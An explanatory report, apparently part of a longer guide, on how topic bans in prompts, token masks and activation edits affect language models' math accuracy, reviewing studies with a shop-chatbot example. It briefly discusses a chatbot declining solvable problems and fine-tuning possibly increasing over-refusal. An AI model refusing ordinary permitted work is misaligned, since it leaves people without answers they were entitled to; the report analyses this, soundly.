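A difference can be real and still fall within the margin a study allows. *NOLLI* (2026) compared each model's scores on English and Korean puzzles, with a margin of 10 points. All 12 models passed, although McNemar's test detected differences of up to 4.8 points in four of them. A loss of almost 5 points in arithmetic would matter, so a claim of "no degradation" means little without its margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found no margin set in advance for any of them.

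### Separating the prompt from the training

If the shop both fine-tunes the model and puts the ban in the system prompt, one before-and-after comparison can't tell which of them did the damage. The owner should test the original and the fine-tuned model, each with and without the ban in the prompt. Suppose GSM8K gives these scores:

| | No ban in the prompt | Ban in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.0% | 94.2% |
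| Fine-tuned model | 94.6% | 92.9% |

The prompt alone lowers the score by 0.8 points and the training alone by 0.4. Together they lower it by 2.1, which is 0.9 more than the sum of the separate drops, perhaps because the training made over-refusal more common. The bottom-left score shows whether the training lowers performance when no ban is in force. This matters especially for training like that of Castricato and colleagues, which teaches a model to obey whichever ban is in the prompt.

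If each comparison has a standard error of about 0.54 points, only the 2.1-point loss is clearly larger than chance would produce. The extra 0.9 points are especially uncertain because they depend on all four scores, which raises the standard error to about 0.76.

Two more runs make the table easier to interpret. In the first, the owner replaces the ban with a harmless instruction of the same length, such as a request to keep a friendly tone. If the original model then scores 94.4%, 0.6 points of the 0.8-point loss come from having any extra instruction in the prompt, and 0.2 points come from the ban. In the second, the owner runs the original model again with no ban. If 45 outcomes change between the two runs without a ban, most of the 50 changes under the ban could be ordinary variation between runs.

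Fine-tuning needs a similar control, because any further training can change a model. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, trained models to give low ratings to statements expressing a particular human value. They also trained a control copy in the same way on the same prompts, but with the model's original ratings as the targets. The shop could likewise train a copy on the same customer requests, paired with the original model's replies. If that copy also gets worse at arithmetic, learning to avoid the rival isn't the cause.

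One training run may also be unrepresentative. Singh compared two methods of compressing models and changed only the sample of text each method used for calibration. This reversed which method scored higher in 5 of 8 comparisons. Fine-tuning is a different process, but it also depends on a choice of data and a random seed, so training several copies would be prudent.

An experiment that uses a mask also needs to run the same prompts without it, so that any difference between those runs is due to the mask and not to the instruction. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) made this comparison in *The Format Tax*, a study of output formats such as JSON.

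Kaplan also checks the measurement. One condition used a faster way of running the model that should, mathematically, leave the distribution of its answers unchanged, so any measured difference would point to a fault in the experiment. This check exposed two software defects that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality. Kaplan also included versions of the model that earlier tests had shown to be worse, to check that the method could detect a loss. The shop could do the same with a smaller model. If the benchmark can't distinguish that model from the original, finding "no difference" for the ban is weak evidence that the ban does no harm.

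If five comparisons are each tested at the 5% level, the probability that at least one looks significant by chance can be as high as 25%, so the owner should decide beforehand which comparison matters most.

### Losses that aren't real

A program usually marks the answers, and it can misread them. Singh had a small Qwen model answer 1,000 GSM8K problems and marked the same answers with two scoring rules from a popular testing program. The stricter rule gave a score of 23.2%, and the other gave 56.6%. The stricter rule looks for a number after a row of hash signs, and it rejected answers such as "$18" because of the dollar sign.

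Another common rule takes the last number in the text as the answer. *Suffix-Constrained Greedy Search Algorithms for Causal Language Models* (Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro, 2026) gives an example in which the model correctly concludes that "you can make 576 hash browns out of 96 potatoes", and the program records 96. A ban could easily cause the same mistake. If the chatbot works out that the shoes cost $204 and then adds that it can only discuss its own 3 branches, the program records 3.

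Lee and colleagues had a similar problem on MATH-500. Their marking program often missed correct answers inside the markup of the required formats, which made the formats look more harmful than they were, so they had a language model compare each answer with the key instead. Hammal and colleagues make the model end with "The answer is:" and a number. For the shop, that would be a second constraint, which the owner would have to apply in every condition.

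A limit on response length causes the same kind of error. In another of Hammal and colleagues' examples, the model reaches the limit in the middle of a subtraction and never gives an answer. A topic ban that makes the model wordier will cause more of these errors, even if its reasoning is just as good.

Refusals also count as wrong answers. If the ban makes the chatbot decline 26 problems, 25 of which it would have solved, its score falls by 1.9 points although it calculates as well as before. Customers still lose those answers, but the remedy is to clarify the instruction rather than improve the chatbot's arithmetic. The owner should report the refusal rate separately, along with accuracy with and without the ban on the problems the chatbot attempted both times. Comparing each condition only on its own attempts would be misleading, because the chatbot may decline the harder problems.

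All of these errors are easy to find by reading the answers that changed, which takes an afternoon for 50 problems. The owner should read the gains too, because correcting only the losses would bias the result in the ban's favor.

### Losses that the test hides

A model that scores 99% on a test can get noticeably worse and still solve most of the problems. Suppose a ban on a topic lowers its odds of solving each problem by 10%. If the model previously solved each problem half the time, its score drops from 50% to 47.4%. If it solved each problem 95% of the time, its score drops by only 0.5 points, and at 99% by only 0.1 points.

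Kaplan's results follow this pattern. Compressing a model to 3 bits per weight lowered its score on a seven-point quality scale by 0.1 points for arithmetic word problems, but by 1.1 points for multi-step mathematics. Someone who tested only the word problems would have concluded that compression did almost no harm.

GSM8K is a weak test for the leading models because they solve nearly all of it. MATH-500 is more useful for the inexpensive models a shop might choose. Lee and colleagues tested ten models released in 2024 and 2025 on it, with extended thinking turned off, and scores ranged from 67.4% for SmolLM3-3B to 91.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, so MATH-500 is probably too easy for them, and perhaps AIME is too.

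Another option, which takes less computation, is to drop the questions whose outcome never changes. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times with some randomness on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. On 5,604 of the 12,032 questions, it was either right every time or wrong every time. Leaving those out nearly halved the computation needed for testing and kept most of the questions on which compressed versions of the model differed from the original. The score on the remaining questions can't be compared with published scores, but that doesn't matter when the owner only wants to compare one model with and without a ban.

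Leaked problems can hide a loss too. GSM8K and MATH have been public since 2021, so a model's training data may include their solutions. A model that has memorized an answer can still give it after its reasoning has got worse. It helps to change the numbers in old problems or to use problems written after the model's training ended. The AIME supplies new problems, but only 30 a year.

Finally, the benchmark may contain almost nothing related to the banned topic, so the owner should write a separate set of problems close to the ban. For the shop, these might compare prices at two sports shops or ask for the prime factors of 84. Suppose there are 20 of them and the ban makes the chatbot fail five that it used to solve. If those five were part of GSM8K, they would lower the score by only 0.38 points and be hard to distinguish from the other changes. In the separate set, they lower the score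 by 25 points, which is just enough for the exact test to detect. But 20 problems can't establish that a ban is safe. Even if none of the results changed, the data would still be compatible with a loss of up to 14 points on problems of that kind.

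## Does blocking words during sampling lower accuracy?

Researchers have mostly tested token masking on output formats, not on topics. The usual format is JSON, a notation that other programs can read. In JSON, the shop's chatbot might answer {"reason": "3 × $80 = $240, minus 15%", "answer": 204}, and a mask would block any token that breaks the notation, such as a greeting before the first bracket. The model can still write almost anything between the quotation marks, whereas a topic ban restricts what the solution can mention. The format experiments are still useful because several measure accuracy on mathematics and some separate the effect of the mask from that of the prompt.

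Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that formats hurt reasoning and that stricter formats generally hurt more. They gave models GSM8K problems and asked for plain text, for JSON, or for JSON with two named fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer:

| Model | Plain text | JSON | JSON with named fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
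| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

These runs differed only in the prompt and used no mask. Much of Claude 3 Haiku's drop probably came from the 60% of its JSON answers that couldn't be parsed. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON could almost always be parsed, and its score still fell 27 points.

Tam and colleagues also tried JSON mode, a setting in commercial services that guarantees valid JSON, which they assume works by masking. GPT-4o mini solved 94.6% of GSM8K problems in plain text, 87.2% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 87.0% in JSON mode. Asking for JSON in the prompt, without masking, produced nearly all of the drop. With a newer setting that also enforces the named fields, the model solved 91.7%.

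On another test, which involved joining the last letters of several words, JSON mode lowered accuracy by changing the order of the response. GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field every time, so it gave its answer before writing any steps. The experiment by Cobbe and colleagues shows how much this can reduce accuracy.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed these conclusions on behalf of .txt, a company that makes software for structured output. A 2024 blog post, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, calls the rebuttal compelling. According to the post, .txt showed that the results for Llama-3-8B came mostly from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the misuse of a language model to read the answers. As its title suggests, the post still concludes that structured outputs can hurt performance.

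### One prompt, with and without the mask

To address the objection, Lee and colleagues ran the same prompt twice, once with a mask and once without. They tested ten models on MATH-500, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. To find the source of the losses, they used the six models with publicly downloadable weights and applied McNemar's test to each of the 72 combinations of model, benchmark and format.

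Accuracy changed significantly in 39 of the 72 combinations. In 36 of those, the prompt alone changed accuracy significantly, and in 12 of the 36 the mask also had a significant effect. In the other three, only the mask had a significant effect. On average, the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and the mask by a further 1.6.

The mask raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Lee and colleagues suspect that asking for a format does harm by changing how much the model writes. The median formatted answer was 162 tokens shorter than the plain one. Among the answers that the format shortened or lengthened most, more than 40% of those that had been right in plain text became wrong. This pattern was almost the same with and without the mask.

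The mathematics results are less favorable to masking. The table shows the change in MATH-500 score, in points, averaged over the same three prompts with and without the mask:

| Model | Plain-text score | JSON, no mask | JSON, mask | XML, no mask | XML, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4% | −6.8 | −12.7 | −6.5 | −10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | −9.1 | −15.6 | −4.6 | −9.3 |
| OLMo3.1-32B | 91.4% | −4.7 | −3.9 | −4.1 | −12.0 |
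| OLMo3-7B | 90.5% | −6.3 | −9.8 | −5.7 | −13.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 67.4% | −11.9 | −22.8 | −6.0 | −13.4 |
| Nemotron3-Nano | 71.7% | −1.0 | −0.9 | −14.2 | −2.7 |

For Qwen3-32B, masking nearly doubles the loss of accuracy from JSON. Lee and colleagues' most detailed prompt describes the format and gives examples. Averaged over all six models and all four formats, that prompt lowers MATH-500 scores by 5.9 points, and masking lowers them by another 3.0. Masking therefore causes about a third of the loss in mathematics.

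The models answered each question only once, with random sampling, so a gap of a point or two in any one cell may be due to chance. Masking can also improve accuracy. It prevented most of Nemotron3-Nano's 14.2-point loss in XML. That loss came almost entirely from one of the three prompts, which gave examples without describing the format.

The XML mask also resembles a small word ban. XML marks its fields with the signs < and >, so Lee and colleagues' mask forbids both signs inside the reasoning. A model can't write x > 3 and has to express the inequality another way. For five of the six models, the XML mask lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points more than the prompt alone did. The missing signs may have contributed, but Lee and colleagues didn't test this, and the JSON mask, which allows both signs, lowered some models' accuracy just as much.

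Newer commercial models did much better. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost almost nothing when the prompt asked for a format, and they scored 2 to 5 points higher on MATH-500 with a JSON mask than in plain text. But GPT-5.4 nano fell from 88.9% to 29.5% with an XML mask. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. Its predecessor, GPT-5 nano, scored 86.7% with the same prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI trained the newer model on masked JSON and that this training didn't carry over to other formats. The same mask can affect closely related models very differently, so the shop needs to test the model it uses.

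### Why another experiment found no loss

Nguyen and colleagues also compared masked and unmasked answers to the same prompts, but found that masking raised scores. They ran nine small models on GSM8K with three ways of producing a formatted answer, and the masked version scored higher in all 27 comparisons.

Masking raised scores by 0.4 to 86.7 points. The largest gain was for Gemma-2-9B, which scored 0% in unmasked JSON and 86.7% in masked JSON. The scoring program could read only 0.2% of its unmasked answers and counted the rest as wrong. Nguyen and colleagues apply strict formatting rules. For example, they reject correct JSON if the model wraps it in the marks that set off a block of code. The mask also required whole-number answers, which changed 28.00 to 28 and earned points for answers that already had the right value. Masking made little difference where nearly all the unmasked JSON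 was already readable. SmolLM3-3B went from 76.7% to 77.1% and Qwen3.5-9B from 91.2% to 91.9%.

This experiment could hardly have shown a loss. The models used greedy decoding, so a mask left an answer unchanged if it already followed the format, and answers that broke the format had scored zero without the mask. Lee and colleagues accepted correct answers in any format, so a mask could lower their scores by replacing a badly formatted correct answer with a well-formatted wrong one. The losses they found don't contradict Nguyen and colleagues' proof that masking does no harm, because that proof, like this experiment, counts only permitted answers as correct.

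The result from Lee and colleagues depends heavily on the scoring rule. Masking lowered the score slightly, from 57.3% to 55.7%, but raised the share of well-formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2%. If badly formatted answers had counted as wrong, and right answers were equally common among well and badly formatted ones, the score would have risen by roughly 19 points, from 32% to 51%.

The shop owner wants to know whether the chatbot still calculates correctly, so Lee and colleagues' rule is the better one to follow. A correct price should count as correct even if the working mentions Prime Sport. The owner can report separately how often the chatbot breaks the ban.

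The two experiments differ in other ways too. GSM8K is easier than MATH-500, and two of Nguyen and colleagues' three methods applied the mask only to the final answer, after the model had reasoned freely.

Nguyen and colleagues also used the 2026 AIME, but they masked every run. They compared masking alone with masking that also forced the model to begin with "Let's think step by step", so their results don't show how masking compares with free sampling. With the forced opening, three models gained 1 to 2.4 points, while Qwen3.5-4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. That drop is only about two problems on a 30-problem test, though each figure averages nine runs. Controlling the wording of the reasoning may help one model and hurt another.

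### When the prompt doesn't mention the mask

If the shop masks the word "Prime" without mentioning it in the prompt, the model has no information that its next word may be unavailable. Schall and de Melo (2025) tested something similar with JSON in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*. They gave 11 models a reading test in which each answer is a phrase from a passage, and counted how often the output contained the right phrase.

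The main comparison used the best prompt for each condition, so the differences in score could come from the prompt, the mask or both. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for instance, scored 81.1% without the mask and 73.7% with it. Another comparison applied the mask with the ordinary prompt, which doesn't mention JSON, and all 11 models scored lower than with no mask. The six models trained to follow instructions lost between 3 and 42 points, and the five without that training lost up to 71. Mistral-7B without instruction training scored 4.6% when the prompt didn't mention JSON and 71.5% when it did.

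Schall and de Melo attribute the lower accuracy to the mask pushing models from their most probable wording into less probable wording. As evidence, they show that the first token of the answer had a lower probability with the mask than without it. However, they looked only at questions that the model got right without the mask and wrong with it, where a drop in probability is to be expected. On MMLU, they blocked nothing and only placed an opening piece of JSON before the model's choice of A, B, C or D. Nine of the 11 models still scored lower, so some of the harm comes from the unfamiliar context and not from blocked tokens.

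The film-review test by Nguyen and colleagues, in which accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points, has the same problem. They prompted the models to return exactly one word, "Positive" or "Negative", but used a mask that allowed only ten substitutes, such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to a word ban, but it is a harsh ban because it blocks the requested answer every time.

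### Hard problems and short limits

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the damage depends on how much spare capacity the model has. Fan didn't use a mask that enforces a grammar, so these results are mainly about prompts, but they help explain why the findings on formats vary so much. The tests included 100 GSM8K problems and 100 of the hardest MATH problems. Fan used a short prompt to request step-by-step thinking, a much longer one to request detailed JSON with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and a check of that step, and a third to request the same content as the JSON in ordinary prose.

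On GSM8K, JSON changed scores by no more than 4 points. On the hard problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with all three prompts, but weaker models suffered:

| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower with JSON mostly because its responses were cut off. Fan limited responses to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of the model's JSON responses hit that limit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 84.0%, less than 5 points below its score with the short prompt. This largely resolves an apparent conflict with Lee and colleagues, who found no loss for the same model using the larger limit and a much simpler format. Fan also found no loss for Claude Haiku 4.5 after cutting the JSON down to one reasoning field and one answer field.

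GPT-4o mini never hit the limit, and raising the limit didn't help. Its JSON was still readable, and Fan suggests that keeping track of brackets and fields leaves less capacity for the calculation. This explanation fits the most extreme case less well. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to submit its answer through a function call, a request passed directly to another program, its score fell from 60% to 10% because the model usually sent the answer without showing any working.

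Fan also tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 AIME problems. Its score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON. It missed ten problems it had solved without JSON and solved three it had missed. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that JSON also hurts strong models on problems near the limit of their ability.

Other work suggests that output format often makes no difference. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues criticize earlier studies for weakly controlled comparisons. Fan reports that they found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, and considers this consistent with the small effects on GSM8K.

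A topic ban doesn't require brackets or fields, so the chatbot has less to keep track of than in Fan's experiments. It could still reach its length limit if a mask blocks the word "prime" and it has to write "a whole number with no divisors except 1 and itself" each time instead.

### Solving first, formatting afterwards

If formatting interferes with reasoning, doing them separately should help. Lee and colleagues had the models answer in plain text, with no mention of a format, and then made a second call to convert the answer. Compared with doing both at once, this significantly improved results for 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened them for two. On MATH-500, the six models lost 5 to 10 points on average when they reasoned and formatted together. With two calls, they scored from 1 point below plain text to 3 points above it. The two-call method takes longer and uses roughly twice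 as many tokens.

Extended thinking, in which the model reasons in a hidden scratchpad before it answers, has a similar effect with a single call. It significantly improved 43 combinations, including 22 of the 24 on MATH-500, but worsened 11, most of them on logic puzzles.

Fan put both stages into one response and told the model to reason before writing the JSON. GPT-4o mini recovered 87% of its loss, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 80%. The GPT-4o mini result is clearer evidence because much of Claude Haiku 4.5's loss came from the length limit.

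Nguyen and colleagues tested a version with less overhead, in which the model reasons without the mask and the mask starts only at the final answer. This adds fewer than 15 tokens. On GSM8K, it scored higher than JSON with the mask on throughout for eight of the nine models and tied for the ninth. Llama-3-8B, for example, scored 77.8% instead of 71.8%.

The shop could adapt this remedy. The chatbot would solve the problem with no ban in force, and a second call would rewrite the solution without the rival's name. The answer would already be written when the ban took effect, so the ban would be less likely to disturb the calculation. This works only if the ban covers what customers see and not the hidden working. Even then, if a customer asks which of two shops is cheaper and the answer is Prime Sport, no rewriting can both answer the question and obey the ban. The experiments tested the method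 only on formats, where this conflict doesn't arise.

### From formats to topics

None of these experiments blocked a topic's vocabulary and then tested the model on mathematics, so any estimate of a topic ban's effect has to account for two differences, one that would raise it and one that would lower it.

A format mask changes a model's output far more often than a topic ban does. In Lee and colleagues' tests, 44% of the unmasked answers broke the format even though the prompt had asked for it, so the mask had to change many of them. In the earlier GSM8K example, only three of the chatbot's 1,319 solutions touched on the banned topic. The 3-point drop from masking on MATH-500 is therefore much too high an estimate for a ban on mentioning a rival shop.

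When a topic mask does act, it can do more harm than a JSON requirement, because some solutions can't be written without naming their subject, while any solution can in principle be written in JSON. Suppose the shop masks "prime" and the model's usual solutions to 40 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 contain the word. Its score could then fall by up to 8 points, with nearly all of the loss in number theory. The model may find good substitutes for most of those solutions, as a person would, or it may make errors like those of the masked model that gave measurements in "unches". The average score on a general benchmark is little help in predicting which will happen, so the owner would have to read those 40 solutions.

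### Editing activations instead of blocking tokens

A developer can also change the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from the text to the next token. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to make models less toxic. The models tested typically have about 1,000 attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current one. The researchers scored each head by how strongly it appeared to cause toxic text and selected those with the highest scores. While the model writes, the method adds a vector to the output of each selected head. This vector points from the average activation for toxic sentences toward the average for harmless ones, and a strength setting controls its size.

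They then tested the edited models on GSM8K. Editing 18 heads lowered LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy from 51.4% to 48.4%, which they call a minimal decrease. But it lowered the model's toxicity score on one of their main tests only from 0.250 to 0.238. In their main experiments with this model, they edited 36 heads, which lowered the toxicity score to 0.183 and GSM8K accuracy to 46.7%. Across the four models, the main settings lowered GSM8K accuracy by 3.5 to 5.5 points.

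All 24 edited versions scored below their originals, and a stronger intervention lowered the score further in all 12 comparisons. Chance could explain a 3-point drop in one model, but it probably doesn't explain this pattern. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads behind toxicity are largely separate from those used for reasoning, but the steady decline suggests that the separation is far from complete.

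School word problems contain almost no toxic language, so neither an ideal ban on it nor a mask on a list of insults would noticeably lower GSM8K scores. Toxicity is more about tone than topic, but a developer could build the same kind of vector from texts that do and don't discuss a rival shop. The same risk would apply, because the edit shifts the model's computation at every token, including those in 36 − 22 = 14, whether or not the forbidden subject has come up.

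## Does forbidding something in the prompt lower accuracy?

Most shop owners would write the ban into the system prompt instead of using a mask. The 1 − Z bound implies that an ideal ban on a rare topic causes almost no loss of accuracy, but it doesn't limit how much the instruction itself can lower accuracy.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured that harm separately in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. They gave a model a set of problems and kept the ones it solved. For each one, they wrote five constraints that the model's solution already met, added them to the problem and asked again. If the original solution had 20 sentences, for instance, a constraint might require at least 18. The share of these problems that the model still solves is its SustainScore.

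The five constraints covered length, keywords (a word to include or avoid), style, method and structure. The models ran at temperature 0, which is effectively greedy decoding. Since the model's usual solution already complies, a perfect mask would leave it unchanged and the SustainScore would be 100%. Any shortfall should therefore come from the extra text in the prompt.

For mathematics, Qi and colleagues used 1,000 problems, a quarter each from GSM8K, MATH-500, SVAMP (short school word problems) and OlympiadBench (competition problems).

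| Model | Solved without constraints | Share of those still solved with five constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 84.9% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.9% | 94.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74.5% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.3% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.7% | 84.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 68.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33.1% | 65.3% |

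The last column covers only the problems that a model solved at the start. Qwen2.5-7B lost 91 of the 673 problems it had solved (13.5%), or 9.1 points on the whole test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 28 problems, or 2.8 points.

The shop wants only one constraint. When Qi and colleagues added a single constraint, the 15 models with up to 72 billion parameters kept an average of 87.5% for length, 89.0% for keywords, 89.6% for style, 90.3% for structure and 90.4% for method. With all five constraints, the same models averaged 87.0%, barely less than with one. If each constraint had an independent effect, the models would have kept only about 57%. Some problems seem to fail after almost any change to the prompt.

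The style result also works as a rough control. A rule about keywords lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points more than a request about tone, so little of the loss seems specific to keywords. But Qi and colleagues don't report results for required and forbidden words separately.

### How much of the loss is due to the constraints?

Adding constraints makes a prompt longer, so Qi and colleagues also tested six models on reworded problems. The rewordings kept the original meaning and added no constraints, but had about as many words as the constrained versions.

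| Model | Reworded, no constraints | Five constraints | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7% | 86.5% | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6% | 87.2% | 5.4 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7% | 91.1% | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2% | 90.3% | 2.9 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9% | 89.9% | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5% | 91.3% | 4.2 |

Rewording alone lowered accuracy by an average of 5.4 points, about half of the 10.6 points that the models lost with constraints, though Qi and colleagues call the drop from rewording negligible. Subtracting that drop leaves a loss of 3 to 8 points from the constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wasn't among the six models, and its entire loss of 3.3 points is within the range that the others lost from rewording alone.

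Rewording lowers the score partly because the metric covers only problems that the model got right the first time. Some of those were narrow successes, so any change to the prompt can turn a few into failures, and the metric doesn't count problems that go from wrong to right. In the earlier GSM8K example, the ban made the chatbot fail 30 of the 1,253 problems it had solved and solve 20 new ones. Its SustainScore would be 1,223/1,253, or 97.6%, although its accuracy fell by only 0.76 points. If it had solved 30 new problems, its SustainScore would still be 97.6%, but its accuracy would not have fallen at all.

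Subtracting the drop from rewording corrects for some of this, but only roughly. Rewording changes the problem itself, and any mistake in the new wording would make the constraints look less harmful than they are. Faulty constraints have the opposite effect. Qi and colleagues checked 200 constraints by hand and found that five didn't match the solution they came from. At that rate, about 12% of problems would have at least one constraint that the original solution broke.

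Changing the instructions about priorities made little difference. With an instruction to put the correct solution first and the constraints second, the six models' average rose from 89.4% to 89.9%. With an instruction to think first and then write an answer that met the constraints, the average fell to 87.1%, mainly because GLM-Z1-32B lost 12 points.

Qi and colleagues also tested eight models with 1 to 16 constraints, each a word that the answer had to include. The models satisfied over 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems, and most of the decline came with the first five constraints. A list of banned words would probably lower accuracy less, because a model has to fit each required word into its solution but needs no extra work to avoid a word it wouldn't have used.

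Models also seem to treat requirements and prohibitions differently. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on sets of constraints that no answer could fully satisfy. The models still included the required words 73 to 100% of the time, but were more likely to break rules about what to avoid.

### A test that counts gains

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested 23 models trained for reasoning on 420 problems from GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME and two other sets. They compared accuracy on the same problems with and without constraints, so the comparison also counted problems that a model solved only with the constraints. Constraints lowered accuracy in 21 of the models, and the average loss was 9.4 points.

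| Model | No constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 72.6% | 70.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.0% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 71.2% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.8% | 36.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 65.5% | 67.6% |

With 420 problems and one randomly sampled answer to each, a change of 2 or 3 points could be chance, but not the 14 to 23 points that each of the six DeepSeek-R1-Distill models lost. DeepSeek made these by training smaller models to imitate the written reasoning of its R1 model. SustainScore shows a similar weakness among smaller distilled models. The distilled Llama-8B still solved 75.2% of the mathematics problems it had solved before, against 87.2% for the ordinary version, but the distilled and ordinary Qwen models scored almost the same at 32 billion parameters.

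These constraints were much more demanding than a ban on mentioning a rival shop. Some required the model to answer in Chinese, write only in capital letters, stay under a word limit or repeat the question before answering, and two-thirds of the problems had two or three constraints at once. The list also included forbidden words and a ban on commas, but Fu and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for either.

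In the four models that Fu and colleagues examined, accuracy fell proportionally more on GSM8K than on the harder AIME problems. A shop whose customers ask only about discounts therefore can't assume that accuracy on easy arithmetic will be unaffected.

### What goes wrong in the answers

In one of the failures that Qi and colleagues print, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out how many crabs three people have together if Bo has 40, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The prompt banned the word "metal", which had nothing to do with the problem, and also required at least 18 sentences, a particular method and a structured style.

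The model correctly found that the three people have 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but then wrote that 40 + 36 + 46 = 86. The correct total is 122, and leaving out Monic's 36 gives 86. When the model verified its answer, it checked the three numbers but not the sum. The ban on "metal" may not have contributed to the error, because the prompt also had other constraints, and padding a two-line calculation to 18 sentences gives a model many chances to make a mistake.

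Qi and colleagues read 50 failed answers from across their tests and sorted the failures into reasoning errors, like the one about the crabs, and presentation errors, such as a missing unit. In mathematics, models that answer directly made more reasoning errors. Models that write out long reasoning first often had the right solution but presented it in a form that the marking program rejected, so part of their measured loss isn't a loss of mathematical ability.

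To look for a cause, Qi and colleagues measured attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens when it computes the next one. At each step, they found the smallest set of tokens that together received half the attention. They then divided the constraint's share of that set by its share of the whole text, so a score of 2 would mean that constraint tokens appeared in the set twice as often as their number alone would predict. In seven models, failed answers had higher scores than successful ones at most steps, and the gap grew toward the end.

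They suggest that too much attention to the constraints interferes with the reasoning. But the model may instead return to the instructions because its reasoning has already gone wrong. The attention measure also rises as the answer gets longer, because the constraint becomes a smaller share of the text, even if its share of the attention stays the same. If failed answers tend to be longer, this could account for some of the gap.

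Fu and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect. They let a model reason, then added the word "Wait" and repeated the constraints just before the final answer. The share of Qwen3-32B's answers that obeyed every constraint rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 30.0%. Reminding a model of its constraints partway through its work can therefore lower accuracy, though the added "Wait" may have contributed. The shop's owner may have reason not to repeat the ban after every customer message.

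### When a ban shortens the answer

A ban can also make a model's explanations much less comprehensive. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, asked seven models 40 questions such as "Explain gradient descent in simple terms." They repeated each question with eight bans, including bans on commas, bullet points and the word "the". A language model acting as judge then compared each constrained answer with an unconstrained one and rated both from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness. Depending on the model and the judge, the bans lowered the average rating by 14 to 48%.

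The effect was much weaker in base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no training in answering requests. These are the changes in rating with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Family | Comma ban | Ban on "the" | All eight bans | All eight bans, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −23.5% | −20.4% | −17.4% | −11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −31.0% | −24.2% | −25.9% | −8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −71.0% | −50.7% | −48.1% | +7% |

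Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, causes the collapse. They think it teaches the model a few templates for a good answer, and that a model that can't use its template gives a short reply instead. The comparison supports them, but the base models' scores also had less room to fall, since their unconstrained answers averaged about 6 out of 10, while those of the tuned models averaged between 8 and 9.

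Size offered no protection. Llama-3.3-70B lost 34.7%, more than its 8-billion-parameter relative, and GPT-4o mini lost 31.0%.

The researchers also tested instructions that companies might really use, since few would forbid commas. A request for a strictly professional tone lowered the ratings of Llama-3.1-8B by 12.6% and those of Qwen2.5-7B by 20.2%. When they told Qwen2.5-7B not to begin with a phrase such as "Certainly!", its average answer shrank from 448 words to 113 and its rating fell by 40.4%. That instruction restricts only the opening of the answer, yet it lowered the rating nearly as much as the average ban on words and punctuation did.

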